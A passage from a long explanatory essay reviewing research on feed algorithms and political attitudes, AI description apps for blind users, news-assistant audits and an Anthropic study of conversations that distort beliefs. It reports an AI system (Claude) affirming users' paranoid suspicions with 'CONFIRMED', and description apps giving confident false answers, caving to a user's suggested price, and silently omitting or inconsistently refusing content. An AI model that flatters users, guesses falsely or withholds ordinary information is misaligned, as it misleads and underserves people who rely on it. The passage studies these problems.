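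These estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval is 0.7 to 8.7 points for policy priorities and 0.8 to 10.2 for the Trump investigations. When the researchers combined all the questions about policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations. This is about half the immediate effect of the one-sided search summaries that Xu and colleagues tested, but it came from weeks of ordinary use. The shift seemed to occur mainly among Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to be sure.

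Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Policy priorities changed by 0.9 points and views of the Trump investigations by 1.0, and both changes could easily be due to chance. A small sample doesn't explain the difference, because this comparison had 3,759 participants and the other had only 1,206.

Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how much they disliked the opposing political side (affective polarization). Researchers usually measure affective polarization with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each side from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

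Gauthier and colleagues also recorded the first 100 posts in both feeds for several hundred participants. Conservative posts were about 20% more likely to appear in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and liberal posts about 3% more likely. Posts from news organisations appeared 58% less often, and posts from political activists 27% more often. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) found a similar pattern in data from a few months earlier, February 2023, when Twitter's algorithmic feed showed right-leaning accounts more often than their follower counts would predict, and left-leaning accounts less often.

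### Accounts that remain in the feed

Switching the algorithm on changes opinions, but switching it off doesn't change them back. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because the algorithm shows users posts from accounts they don't follow, and users choose to follow some of them. They still see those accounts' posts when they return to the chronological feed.

The researchers found evidence of this in the accounts that participants followed. People who had switched the algorithm on were 3.7 percentage points more likely to follow a conservative account than people who had left it off, and the difference was clearest for conservative activists' accounts. Using the algorithm also changed what people would see if they went back to a chronological feed. Roughly 24% of the posts in that feed would come from conservative accounts for people who had used the algorithm for seven weeks, compared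 with roughly 15% for people who had never switched it on.

Most participants in the switching-off experiment had probably used the algorithm for much longer than seven weeks. If they already followed accounts it had introduced to them, turning it off would leave much of its influence in place.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it directly, because no participant had the algorithm switched on for seven weeks and then off again. People who had chosen the chronological feed before the study may also differ from other users. For instance, they may care more about controlling what they see, and react differently when they lose that control. The researchers adjusted for age, education and other characteristics and the results held, but they acknowledge that they couldn't adjust for personality.

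For a better test, researchers could take people who normally use the chronological feed, switch half of them to the algorithmic feed for seven weeks, and then switch them back. If the two groups still had different opinions six months later, the algorithm's effect would have outlasted its use. Researchers could also ask some participants to unfollow every account they had added during the seven weeks, to see whether those accounts were sustaining the effect.

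People probably won't prune their follow lists unprompted, and prompting may not be enough. *Follow Nudges without Budges* (2025) reports an experiment in which nudging people who followed sources of misinformation didn't change whom they followed.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

An earlier study, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), tested only what happens when the algorithm is switched off. Working with Meta during the 2020 US election, the researchers gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months, while others kept the algorithmic one.

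*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that people with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook, their exposure to uncivil posts fell by almost half, but the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds. *First findings shed light on role of social media algorithms* (UT Austin, 2023) reports that people with the chronological feed also saw more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences.

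Yet the researchers detected no change in polarization, political participation or knowledge of the election. Two related experiments on Facebook also had no detectable effect on polarization. One removed reshared posts, and the other cut content from politically like-minded sources by about a third.

Because participants had been using the algorithm before the study, these results are what one would expect if its influence persisted. They are also consistent with feed algorithms having little political influence, which is how some people interpreted them. The researchers suggested that three months might be too short, and pointed out that participants' friends still had algorithmic feeds, which affected what those friends passed on.

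Researchers also dispute which algorithm the experiment tested. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed around the election, partly to limit false claims of voter fraud. They estimate that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% during this period. The people who kept the algorithmic feed were therefore using an unusually cautious version of it.

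Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. If the chronological feed had 100 untrustworthy posts, an algorithmic feed of the same length would have about 59. If the emergency changes had lowered that count by 24%, it would have been about 78 without them, so the ordinary algorithm would have reduced untrustworthy content by only about 22%. This calculation is only a rough illustration, because the two groups of researchers defined untrustworthy content differently and the emergency changes didn't cover exactly the same dates as the experiment.

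Bagchi and colleagues' criticism is mainly about what people saw, and it gives no direct evidence that attitudes would have changed if Meta had left its algorithm alone. But it shows that a company can alter a feed during a study without the researchers reporting it. Michael Wagner, who observed the Meta project as an independent rapporteur, called the studies rigorous but, Iyer reports, also concluded that Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that limited the researchers' independence.

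### Moving hostile posts up and down

A chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of the changes may cancel each other out. On Facebook, for example, it showed people fewer uncivil posts but more political ones. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed only one kind of content in the feed (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025).

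Researchers recruited 1,256 X users before the 2024 US election and had them install a browser extension. Each time a participant opened the feed, the extension sent the posts to a language model, which checked the political ones for eight features, such as hostility towards the other party or support for undemocratic practices. A post with at least four of these counted as hostile. In one experiment, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed. In a separate one, it added more of them. The study lasted ten days, with three days to measure participants' normal experience followed by seven days of reranking.

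The day after the study ended, people who had seen fewer hostile posts rated the opposing side 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group did (interval 0.15 to 4.06), and people who had seen more rated it 2.48 degrees colder than theirs did (interval −4.79 to −0.17). Both intervals come close to zero, but the two effects were similar in size and opposite in direction, which is reassuring.

Americans have been growing colder towards the opposing party for decades, and Piccardi and colleagues compare these changes with about three years of that trend. This implies a rate of about 0.7 degrees a year, so 2.11 degrees corresponds to three years and 2.48 degrees to 3.6 years.

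The comparison is useful for judging the effect's size, but it makes the effect sound more durable than the evidence supports. The day after a week of altered feeds, someone who would have rated the other side at 20 rates it at about 22. The national change has lasted, and Good Authority's *Americans' views of the opposite party have declined even further* (2025) reports that it continued in 2024. Nobody checked whether the participants' change lasted a month. *Why Depolarization is Hard* (2025), which combined 77 attempts to reduce hostility between the parties, found an average improvement of 5.4 points that faded within two weeks. Fading might matter less if a feed kept reranking posts every day.

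About 74% of participants said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience. These people didn't know what was making them feel warmer towards political opponents, though the change may be welcome. It is also unclear whether the altered feed gave a truer picture, because that depends on whether the ordinary feed exaggerated how hostile people are. If it didn't, hiding hostile posts made politics seem friendlier than it is.

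### Five alternative rankings

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such changes would still have an effect over months, in a study of 9,386 people who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a desktop computer. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension gave each of them either the ordinary feed or one of five alternatives. Two promoted posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of those also demoted insults and outrage. A third showed posts that challenged stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans. The fourth favoured political posts that a language model predicted both sides would value, and the fifth added news from reliable sources across the political spectrum.

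Together, the alternatives reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt cooler towards their own party. Of the five alternatives, only the one that also demoted outrage and the one that added news had statistically significant effects individually.

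The change is very small and barely reached statistical significance. The researchers measured ten main outcomes, so one result of that strength wouldn't be very surprising even if the alternatives had no effect. The result is more convincing because all five alternatives moved polarization in the same direction, as Piccardi and colleagues' reranking had. The effect might be larger if companies also changed their phone apps, which the extension couldn't reach.

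Adding news to people's feeds didn't measurably improve their knowledge of the news, though technical delays gave them less time with the extra news before the final survey. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, particularly when the extension added news or posts that challenged stereotypes. They spent less time on Facebook and Reddit but more on X, so a feed designed to improve political relations doesn't always reduce the time people spend on a platform.

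### Recommended videos

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the popular claim that YouTube's recommendations radicalise people. They couldn't change YouTube, so they built a site that looked like it and used real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. Their four experiments included 8,883 people.

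In the first three experiments, participants watched a video and then chose the next from four recommendations, up to a total of five videos. Some participants got two recommendations that agreed with the video they had just watched, while others got three. The more one-sided recommendations changed what people watched but had almost no effect on their opinions. The clearest exceptions were small. In one experiment, for example, conservatives who got the more one-sided recommendations moved 0.03 further to the right on a scale from zero to one.

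The difference between the two groups' viewing was also small. The one-sided recommendations changed the share of liberal videos that liberals chose by six percentage points, and the share that conservatives chose by 12. Over four choices, this is about a quarter to half of one video. The fourth experiment was a stronger test of radicalisation because it assigned some people a sequence of increasingly extreme videos. They ended up with much the same opinions as people whose videos stayed equally extreme throughout.

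Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average. The results are good evidence against the idea that one evening of recommendations radicalises most viewers, but Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects from months of use or on a small, susceptible group. Unlike YouTube, their site didn't use people's viewing histories to personalise recommendations.

### Why the results differ

| Experiment | What changed | How long | Effect on attitudes |
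|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues | X's algorithm switched on | 7 weeks | Opinions on policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations to the right |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X's algorithm switched off | 7 weeks | None detected |
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook's and Instagram's algorithms switched off | 3 months | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer or more hostile posts on X | 7 days | Feelings about the other side 2.1 degrees warmer or 2.5 colder |
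| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankings on three platforms | Up to 6 months | Gap between ratings of the two parties 1.5 degrees smaller |
| Liu and colleagues | More one-sided recommendations on an imitation of YouTube | 23 minutes | Almost none |

Neither the X experiment nor the Meta experiments found that switching an algorithm off affected political attitudes. The X result for switching an algorithm on is compatible with Meta's findings, because switching it on need not have the opposite effect to switching it off. Nobody has tested switching the algorithm on for Facebook users, so it is unknown whether the result would match the one on X.

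The experiments' lengths do not fully explain why their results differ. A week of reranking by Piccardi and colleagues changed people's feelings, while three months of a chronological feed had no detectable effect. The reranking cut exposure to hostile posts by 91%, and those posts were the content most likely to affect the feelings being measured. But a short duration is a serious limitation when an experiment finds no effect, as in the YouTube study.

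The platforms also differ in how much political content they show. About half the posts that Gauthier and colleagues recorded on X were political. On Facebook, posts linking to political news made up only about 4% of what American adults saw during the 2020 election, according to Iyer. Posts linking to political news are a narrower category than political posts, but the gap is large enough to suggest that Facebook's algorithm had less political material to rearrange.

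The direction of the political effect of X's algorithm may depend on the time and place. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), researcher Walter Quattrociocchi suggests that the algorithm promoted engaging posts, which happened to be conservative in that setting. The effect on engagement may also vary. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulated a switch to a chronological feed and found that engagement rose in about a third of the months and fell in the others.

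Some attitudes are also easier to change than others. People may have no firm opinion about a new criminal investigation, while their party loyalty may go back decades. X's algorithm changed the first kind of attitude but not the second. It also left affective polarization unchanged, but feeds can affect polarization, since it changed when researchers targeted hostile posts.

Someone who changed her mind after reading X may have had good reasons, but a hidden ranking influenced which reasons she came across, much as the hidden commission influenced which pharmacies the visitor considered. None of these results shows that people became less accurate. Whether inflation matters more than health care, for example, has no correct answer.

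### From a feed to a street

The visitor's glasses also select what she sees, but we can't use the experiments on feeds to estimate how large the glasses' effects would be. Feed users can still search for a post that was ranked low, open a newspaper or talk to a neighbour. *Consensus or conflict?*, a review of research on recommender systems, finds more evidence that these systems narrow what people see than that they cut people off from other information.

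The visitor can check what she reads in a feed about a street by going to look at it. If her glasses edit the street, what she sees there has already gone through the same software. She can take the glasses off, but she needs a reason to, and companions who see something different may only add to the confusion. A small effect in a feed could therefore be larger in an edited view, because fewer other sources would counteract it. One explanation for the null results on Facebook is that even a large change in a feed is a small change in everything a person reads and hears. That explanation would be much less reassuring for a device she wore all day, because it could change far more of what she perceives.

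There are also reasons to expect smaller effects. A visitor can easily check many claims about a street, such as whether a shop marked "open" is open, but she can't check opinions about a criminal investigation in the same way. Much of what she sees in a town also has nothing to do with politics, and a ranking of cafés is unlikely to change how she feels about an opposing party.

The proposed explanation for X's lasting effect applies to other systems better than the numbers do, because it requires only that a system introduce people to things and that they keep some of them. After a month with the commission-driven glasses, a visitor will have favourite cafés, familiar routes and a pharmacy she always uses, and the cafés and pharmacy may all be businesses that pay the maker.

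### Opting out

The experiment on X suggests that the option to switch off algorithmic selection, which companies can cite in answer to worries about it, protects users less than it seems to. A user who returns to the chronological feed after seven weeks stops the algorithm from choosing new posts for her, but she still follows the accounts it led her to and perhaps keeps the opinions she formed while using it. This makes the default important, and on X it was the algorithmic feed.

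Taking off the glasses reveals more than switching to a chronological feed does. The feed still shows only the accounts a user has chosen, whereas a visitor looking at the unedited street can see every shop, including the ones the glasses left out. But she may no longer look for them, because if she came to believe that the pharmacy on the square was the nearest, she has no reason to search the side streets for another.

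An X user could undo more of the algorithm's selection if she knew which of her choices had come from it. With a list of the accounts it had introduced, for example, she could decide which to keep. She might keep most of them, and they would then be her own choice in a way they weren't before. Without the list, she would have to judge each account without knowing how she came to follow it.

Persistence also affects how companies should test their own products. If a company switches off a filter for a random group of long-standing users and their opinions don't change, the filter may never have influenced them, or its influence may have persisted after it was switched off. To distinguish these possibilities, the company would need to compare people who have never used the filter with similar people who are just starting to use it.

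## Studies of AI descriptions and summaries in everyday use

Many blind and low-vision people already use AI to learn what is around them. They photograph something with a phone, and an app describes the scene, reads out any text or answers a question about it. Popular apps include Seeing AI, made by Microsoft, and Be My Eyes, which connects blind people with sighted volunteers and now also has an AI feature, Be My AI.

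Researchers have interviewed blind people who use AI description apps and collected records of their questions and the apps' answers. The findings are also relevant to a visitor who uses AI to translate signs in a language she can't read. She can't check the translation by looking at the sign, just as blind users often can't check a description by looking.

### Captions that people explained away

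In *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2016) observed six blind people using Twitter. The researchers had prepared 14 posts with images and AI-generated captions. Six captions were mostly accurate, four left out something important and four were completely wrong. Participants knew that software had written the captions and that some would be mistaken.

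In one post, Hillary Clinton asked readers to prove wrong the people who say "our best days are behind us". The photo showed her walking onto a stage, but the caption described a man doing a skateboard trick at night and added that the software wasn't really confident. One participant made the caption fit the post by imagining that the skateboarder was an older man. In another post, a picture of two copies of Michelangelo's *David* appeared beside the headline "Why isn't Italy kinder to gays?", but the caption described someone with a tennis racquet. A different participant, hearing this caption, guessed that the player might be gay.

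These explanations were reasonable, since people often post pictures only loosely related to the text. But the mismatch was also the participants' best evidence that the caption was wrong, and someone who explains away every mismatch can't use them to detect errors.

The woman who imagined the older skateboarder had said that she only half trusted such captions and asked her daughter about a photo before sharing it. But she said of this one, "I probably would have just retweeted it", and expected her friends would then have complained about her posting politics.

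MacLeod and colleagues next ran an online experiment with 100 blind and visually impaired people. Some heard how likely each caption was to be right, and others how likely it was to be wrong. When a caption fitted badly with its post, average trust on a three-point scale was 2.0 in the first group and 1.8 in the second. Hearing the chance of error made people a little more suspicious of these captions, but it couldn't help when the software's estimate was wrong. For a picture of an alligator crossing a golf course, the software gave a 98% chance that it showed a horse in a green field.

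### Good descriptions and unreliable answers

AI descriptions have improved greatly since then. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) had 20 blind and low-vision people use the app VisionPal for two weeks in late 2024. The app ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and worked much like Seeing AI. It gave participants a one-sentence description of each photo, and they could then ask questions about it. Participants submitted 551 entries, and the researchers compared the app's output with the photos.

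About 92% of the descriptions contained nothing false. *Investigating Use Cases of AI-Powered Scene Description Applications* (2024), an earlier diary study by the same team, used an older kind of captioning software, and only 32% of the software's descriptions matched how a person would describe the scene.

VisionPal did much worse when people asked it questions. The researchers judged that the photos contained enough information to answer 549 of them.

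| VisionPal's response | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 311 | 57% |
| Incomplete, but nothing false | 35 | 6% |
| Partly false | 43 | 8% |
| Entirely false | 79 | 14% |
| Declined to answer | 59 | 11% |
| Ignored the question or failed technically | 22 | 4% |

False information appeared in 122 responses, or 22%. For questions about text, the figure was 35%. Many errors were hard to notice, such as a wrong address or cooking time, or a 100-milligram dose of medicine confused with a 200-milligram one.

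GPT-4o would probably have done better on randomly chosen questions about the same photos, because participants tended to ask about small details the description had left out or the exact words on a label. But those are also the questions for which people most need an app.

The table also shows how often the app guessed when it couldn't answer correctly. Of the 181 questions it answered falsely or declined to answer, it gave false information on 122, or 67%. This guessing rate is different from an overall error rate. Suppose one model answers 95 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on the other five. Its guessing rate is 100%, but it makes only five errors. A second model that answers 60 correctly, declines 30 and guesses wrongly on ten has a guessing rate of only 25%, but makes twice as many errors. The visitor would get more correct answers from the first model, though the second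 would more often let her know that she needed to ask someone else.

Participants rated the trustworthiness of VisionPal's information at 3.76 out of five on average. They gave one of the two lowest ratings in only 26 of the 446 entries with a completed survey. Low ratings typically came from people who had checked the answer immediately, by acting on it or asking a sighted person. For example, one man asked whether his cheese had blue mould, and the app reported none, but a friend nearby could see it. Without the friend there, he might have rated the same answer highly.

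The version of GPT-4o in the study was more than two years old by late 2026. Newer models probably make fewer of these errors, but people may also check their answers less. One participant gradually stopped cross-checking VisionPal's responses after they had repeatedly been accurate, much as the visitor stopped comparing the marks in her glasses with the shop windows.

### How users catch errors

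Errors are easiest to catch when they conflict with something the user already knows. For *Misfitting With AI*, Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 blind and low-vision people in 2023 about how they verify what apps tell them. One photographed the shelves of a familiar bar, and Be My AI listed brands the bar didn't sell. Others were so used to hearing ".corn" at the end of web addresses that they corrected it to ".com" without thinking.

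Many experienced users deliberately build up this kind of knowledge. They advised beginners to play with an app when a mistake wouldn't matter, and to learn its strengths and weaknesses before relying on it. Many entries in the 2024 diary study also came from people testing the app on things they could already identify, although the researchers thought taking part in a study might have encouraged this.

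People have the least prior knowledge to check an app's answers against when they need the app most. *More Than Just Access* (Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter, 2026), based on interviews with 19 blind and low-vision users of generative AI, describes this as a direct constraint on epistemic autonomy. One interviewee caught a wrong measurement only because they knew the subject. Someone who didn't know it would have had more reason to ask and less chance of noticing the mistake.

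According to earlier research summarised in *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), blind people decide whether to verify an answer partly by how believable it seems. This works for ridiculous errors but not for plausible ones. In interviews by Alharbi and colleagues, one person described a ridiculous error, in which an app identified their cat as a rattlesnake. Another had used Seeing AI to read a work document dated "10/01", meaning 10 January, and the app gave the date as 1 October, which sounded plausible.

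Other senses provide better checks, because they don't depend on the camera or the model. Some people shake a can to hear whether it contains beans or corn. One interviewee rejected the description "ice pop" after feeling corn on the cob through its wrapping. Another used Be My AI to read the extension number on an office phone, then called the number to check it. The number was wrong, and the school counsellor's phone rang instead.

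People also compare apps or ask the same app twice. *Say It My Way* (2026) describes 11 blind people who submitted 363 interactions with Be My AI from their daily lives. One asked several times about dark colours, such as black and navy, and trusted an answer that stayed the same. But agreement is weak evidence when the answers come from one model, as with the visitor's glasses and earbuds. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues note that Seeing AI and Be My AI both use models like OpenAI's GPT-4V, so switching apps may not help much either.

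When the photo caused the problem, taking another one is a better way to use the same model. In *Say It My Way*, the information people wanted was sometimes missing from the picture or unreadable, and additional photos solved 66% of those cases. A new angle can show the missing half of a label, but it won't help if the model misreads clear print.

A user who suspects an error also has to be careful how she asks about it. Be My AI told a man shopping for a dog bed that the price was $699.90. When he asked whether it was actually $69.99, the app changed its answer to match. The researchers couldn't tell whether it had processed the image again or simply repeated his figure. A question that didn't mention a price would have been a better test. A suggestion can also fail to change the app's answer. For one of Alharbi and colleagues' interviewees, Be My AI called a white cane a hiking pole and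 kept doing so after a follow-up question suggested "white cane".

When something goes wrong, blind users often can't tell whether the model failed or they took a bad photo. *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) reports that people tend to blame themselves; one interviewee put it as "garbage in, garbage out". This affects whether their trust in the app is justified, because someone who blames her own photography for every error won't lower her estimate of the app's reliability, however many she catches.

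A few participants in *Say It My Way* accepted the AI's wrong readings of things like microwave panels and washing-machine knobs. They trusted these readings by default because the readings were hard to check.

### What people still ask other people

In Dey and colleagues' interviews, people let AI help with emails and presentations but preferred a human for financial, medical or navigation information. Participants in *Say It My Way* similarly wanted a sighted person to read medication labels, or at least to use several AI tools instead of one. One woman would not use the app in the street because it would distract her from her surroundings.

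People don't always keep to these rules. Participants in the VisionPal study asked the app to identify medications and confirm doses, although the researchers had told them not to base critical decisions on its answers alone. They may have checked those answers afterwards. But one of Dey and colleagues' interviewees had become less wary of using AI tools for things like taking a picture of a card because "convenience kind of wins", and convenience could also lead people to skip checking.

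Users also can't easily know in advance which questions are important. The expiry date on a bag of salad may seem minor, but misreading it could make someone ill. Dey and colleagues point out that reserving AI for low-stakes tasks leaves users to predict where a failure would be serious.

Even so, users say they have become much more independent. They no longer have to ask relatives to read every label and can save their requests for things that need a person. They can also keep personal matters private. One man in the VisionPal study had the app read a letter about his salary. A Paralympic athlete used it to check on her guide dog while she ran on a treadmill, and a sculptor asked how his clay pieces would look to sighted people.

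These gains make it hard to describe reliance on AI as a simple loss of autonomy. The man with the salary letter depended on software that often misread text, but without it he would have had to show the letter to another person and depend on them instead. Carter and Levy's view that worthwhile autonomy requires outside support fits his case well. He chose the question and decided who would learn the answer, but he couldn't easily check whether the app had read the figures correctly.

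Most of the people in these studies were experienced users, and several research teams recruited them through organisations for blind people. People who tried an app and gave up are probably missing. The participants may therefore be better at catching errors and happier with the apps than the average user.

### Refusals, omissions and tone

An app can interfere with a person's inquiries by withholding information, even when it makes no mistakes. VisionPal read the details on an envelope for one participant but refused the same request from another. It did not describe gender or eye colour to one woman, but gave other people information about their own appearance. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues concluded that developers' safety decisions can stop blind people from getting information they would struggle to get privately any other way.

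A silent omission is worse than a refusal, because a refusal is obvious and the person can ask someone else. A participant in *Say It My Way* began asking detailed questions about images after the AI once left out things it treated as "inappropriate". He wanted descriptions of everything visible, as objective and neutral as possible. If he had not discovered the omission, he would have had no reason to change how he asked.

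Tone can be a problem too. One participant in the VisionPal study found it manipulative when a description called a scene a "warm setting", and said, "I don't think the app should tell me how I should feel". A sighted person can compare such a phrase with the room, but it may be the only evidence of the mood for someone who can't see. She was willing to rely on the app for what was in the room, but wanted to form her own feelings about it. Carter, Levy and their colleagues draw a similar distinction between deferring about facts and deferring about values.

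### From phones to glasses

The evidence on AI glasses comes more from structured tests than from everyday use. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a survey of the technology, includes a test of LifeInsight, a prototype that answers visual questions. Thirteen blind and low-vision people each tried six prepared scenarios, and 63 of the 78 attempts (81%) succeeded. *From Seeing to Acting* (2026), another survey, warns against treating better recognition as proof of lasting gains in independence. The LifeInsight test also doesn't show whether people would still be checking the answers a month later.

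Glasses could remove the need to aim a phone, but they raise other problems. *Sighted by Default* (2025) reports on the needs of 15 blind and low-vision people. Ten stressed that delays could lead to failure or injury when surroundings are changing. Fourteen wanted audio that leaves their ears free, because they use sound to perceive what is around them. If a device's speech masks the sound of traffic, the user loses one of the best independent checks on its description. Unreliable output frustrated all seven participants who had used AI assistants.

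### Audits of news answers

Sighted people also rely on AI for things they can't check by looking, such as the news. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to test AI assistants' answers to questions about current affairs. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public media organisations in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They evaluated more than 3,000 answers in June and July 2025, according to a companion guide by the EBU and BBC.

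In their main report, the EBU and BBC found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Problems with sources were the most common, affecting 31% of answers. An assistant might attribute an incorrect claim to a broadcaster that never made it. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports that 81% of the answers had some problem, counting minor ones, and that some answers presented opinion or satire as fact.

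An answer can count toward the 45% figure if it describes an event correctly but cites the wrong article, so the figure doesn't measure how many answers would have given readers a false belief about the news. A wrong citation still matters because readers would use it to check the claim, but it does a different kind of harm from a wrong election result.

Much of the sourcing problem also came from one assistant, Gemini, which had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers. Each of the other three was below 25%, so the overall average of 31% doesn't describe any of the four well. If the four contributed equal numbers of answers, the other three averaged only about 17%.

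The assistants were improving. According to ASIS, significant problems appeared in 51% of answers to questions about BBC news in the BBC's February 2025 study and in 37% in the later one. These results are over a year old, and the products change quickly. The EBU (2025) was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

Public broadcasters know the subject well, but they have reason to judge errors strictly because AI assistants compete with them for readers, and the EBU used the results to press regulators to enforce laws on information integrity. Their standards for invented quotations and misattributed claims are still close to what a reader would want.

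People rarely click the links in AI summaries, so few would discover a sourcing error themselves, as Lack and colleagues noted. But click records can't show whether someone needed to check. A person who looks up the capital of Australia and a person who misses a train because a summary misreported a strike date would both appear in the data as a search without a click.

### Conversations that could distort beliefs

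*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from a single week in December 2025. It therefore covers what people actually discuss with an AI system, rather than questions chosen by auditors. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, so the company helped study its own product, but this also gave the researchers data that outsiders rarely get.

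The researchers looked for what they call situational disempowerment. A person is disempowered in this sense to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A transcript usually doesn't reveal what someone believes or values, so the researchers mainly rated each conversation's potential to have one of these effects, as none, mild, moderate or severe. They also looked for signs that the effect had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or expressing regret.

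| Type of distortion | Example of severe potential | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Claude confirms a delusion | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only Claude's moral guidance | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

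Severe cases involving beliefs about reality occur in about one conversation in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues estimate that, at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases among them.

Moderate and severe cases were more common on personal subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Software made up around 40% of all use, which lowers the overall rate.

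Claude rarely made things up outright. It most often risked distorting someone's view of reality by agreeing too readily. In one group of conversations, users described ordinary events, such as technical glitches or coincidences, as signs that someone was following them. Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED", and the users then built further suspicions on that answer. Claude also gave precise answers to questions it had no way to settle, most often about what another person was thinking or feeling.

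To protect users' privacy, the researchers used software to read the conversations. A small Claude model screened out irrelevant ones, and a larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated and then summarised the rest. The researchers grouped the summaries by theme. To test the ratings, they compared a sample with human ratings, and over 95% were within one level of the human rating.

Agreement within one level of the human rating is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because software that rated every conversation as mild would pass in all but the severe cases. Small errors also matter more when severe cases are rare. If the software wrongly rated just 0.05% of harmless conversations as severe for beliefs about reality, it would produce about 750 false cases in 1.5 million conversations, out of roughly 1,140 rated severe. Sharma and colleagues caution against treating their rates as precise.

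By contrast, the researchers think their figures for distortion that actually happened are probably too low, because they could detect it only if the user gave some sign of it in the same conversation. Someone who came to believe a false accusation and ended a friendship a week later wouldn't be counted.

In a separate set of conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got more positive ratings than average, as did those in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs. Ratings were lower than average when users had acted in a way that didn't fit their values, often because they regretted it. Some had sent a partner or relative messages that Claude wrote, and later said things like "it wasn't me". These users could recognise that a message didn't sound like them, whereas users who had adopted a false belief thought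 it was true.

The potential for distortion also rose in this set of rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers couldn't establish why. Claude may have changed, people may have become more willing to discuss personal problems with it, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

Under this definition, depending on AI isn't disempowering by itself. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars because she has GPS isn't disempowered, and people may defer to an expert without losing anything. Matheson and Levy would agree. But the definition is a poor fit for the visitor whose glasses secretly leave out shops that pay no commission. She isn't disempowered by this standard as long as she forms no false beliefs and buys what she values, even though the maker of the glasses has decided which shops she considers.

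### What people would otherwise have believed

Observation reveals errors and habits, but it seldom shows what people would have believed without the AI. The users who thought someone was following them often brought that suspicion to the conversation. Claude's agreement may have turned a passing worry into a conviction, or they might have become just as convinced by talking to strangers online. Researchers can't tell which from the transcripts, because nobody observed the same people having a different conversation.

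The comparison can also favour the AI. VisionPal gave false information in response to 22% of answerable questions, but a blind person alone at home may otherwise have no information, or a long wait for a volunteer. The man with the mouldy cheese could have asked the friend beside him, who could see the mould. Whether an app with a given error rate leaves its users better informed depends on what they would have done without it, which a diary of their app use doesn't record.

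### Stated trust and actual reliance

Surveys can show how widely people use AI, but use is different from trust. DW, the German broadcaster, cites the Reuters Institute's finding that 7% of people who get news online used AI chatbots for it in 2025, including 15% of those under 25. Some of these users may have checked every answer, and some people who avoided chatbots may have preferred newspapers without thinking chatbots were unreliable.

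Asking people how much they trust AI also has limits. *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026) describes earlier interviews in which blind people said they approached AI tools sceptically. The woman who imagined an older skateboarder was also sceptical when the researchers asked her about captions in general, yet she would have shared the photo. A survey would have recorded that she trusts captions about half the time, but it is hard to predict from that what she does with a particular caption.

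People's stated trust does, however, seem to reflect how accurate an app is overall. Average trust was 2.43 on a four-point scale in the diary study, which used older software, and the equivalent of 3.07 in the VisionPal study, where the descriptions were far more accurate. The participants were different, but a rise is what one would expect if people learn roughly how good an app is. They were much less able to tell which of its answers were wrong. Someone about to take a tablet needs to know whether the app has read that particular label correctly, and she can't work this out from knowing how good the app is overall.

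## Safeguards and how well they work

Safeguards can notify people that software has changed what they see, let them check it, give them control over the change, or provide a trustworthy source. One of these doesn't guarantee the others. If a photo of a flooded street is labeled as AI-generated, viewers learn where it came from but still don't know whether the street is flooded.

### Labels on misleading images

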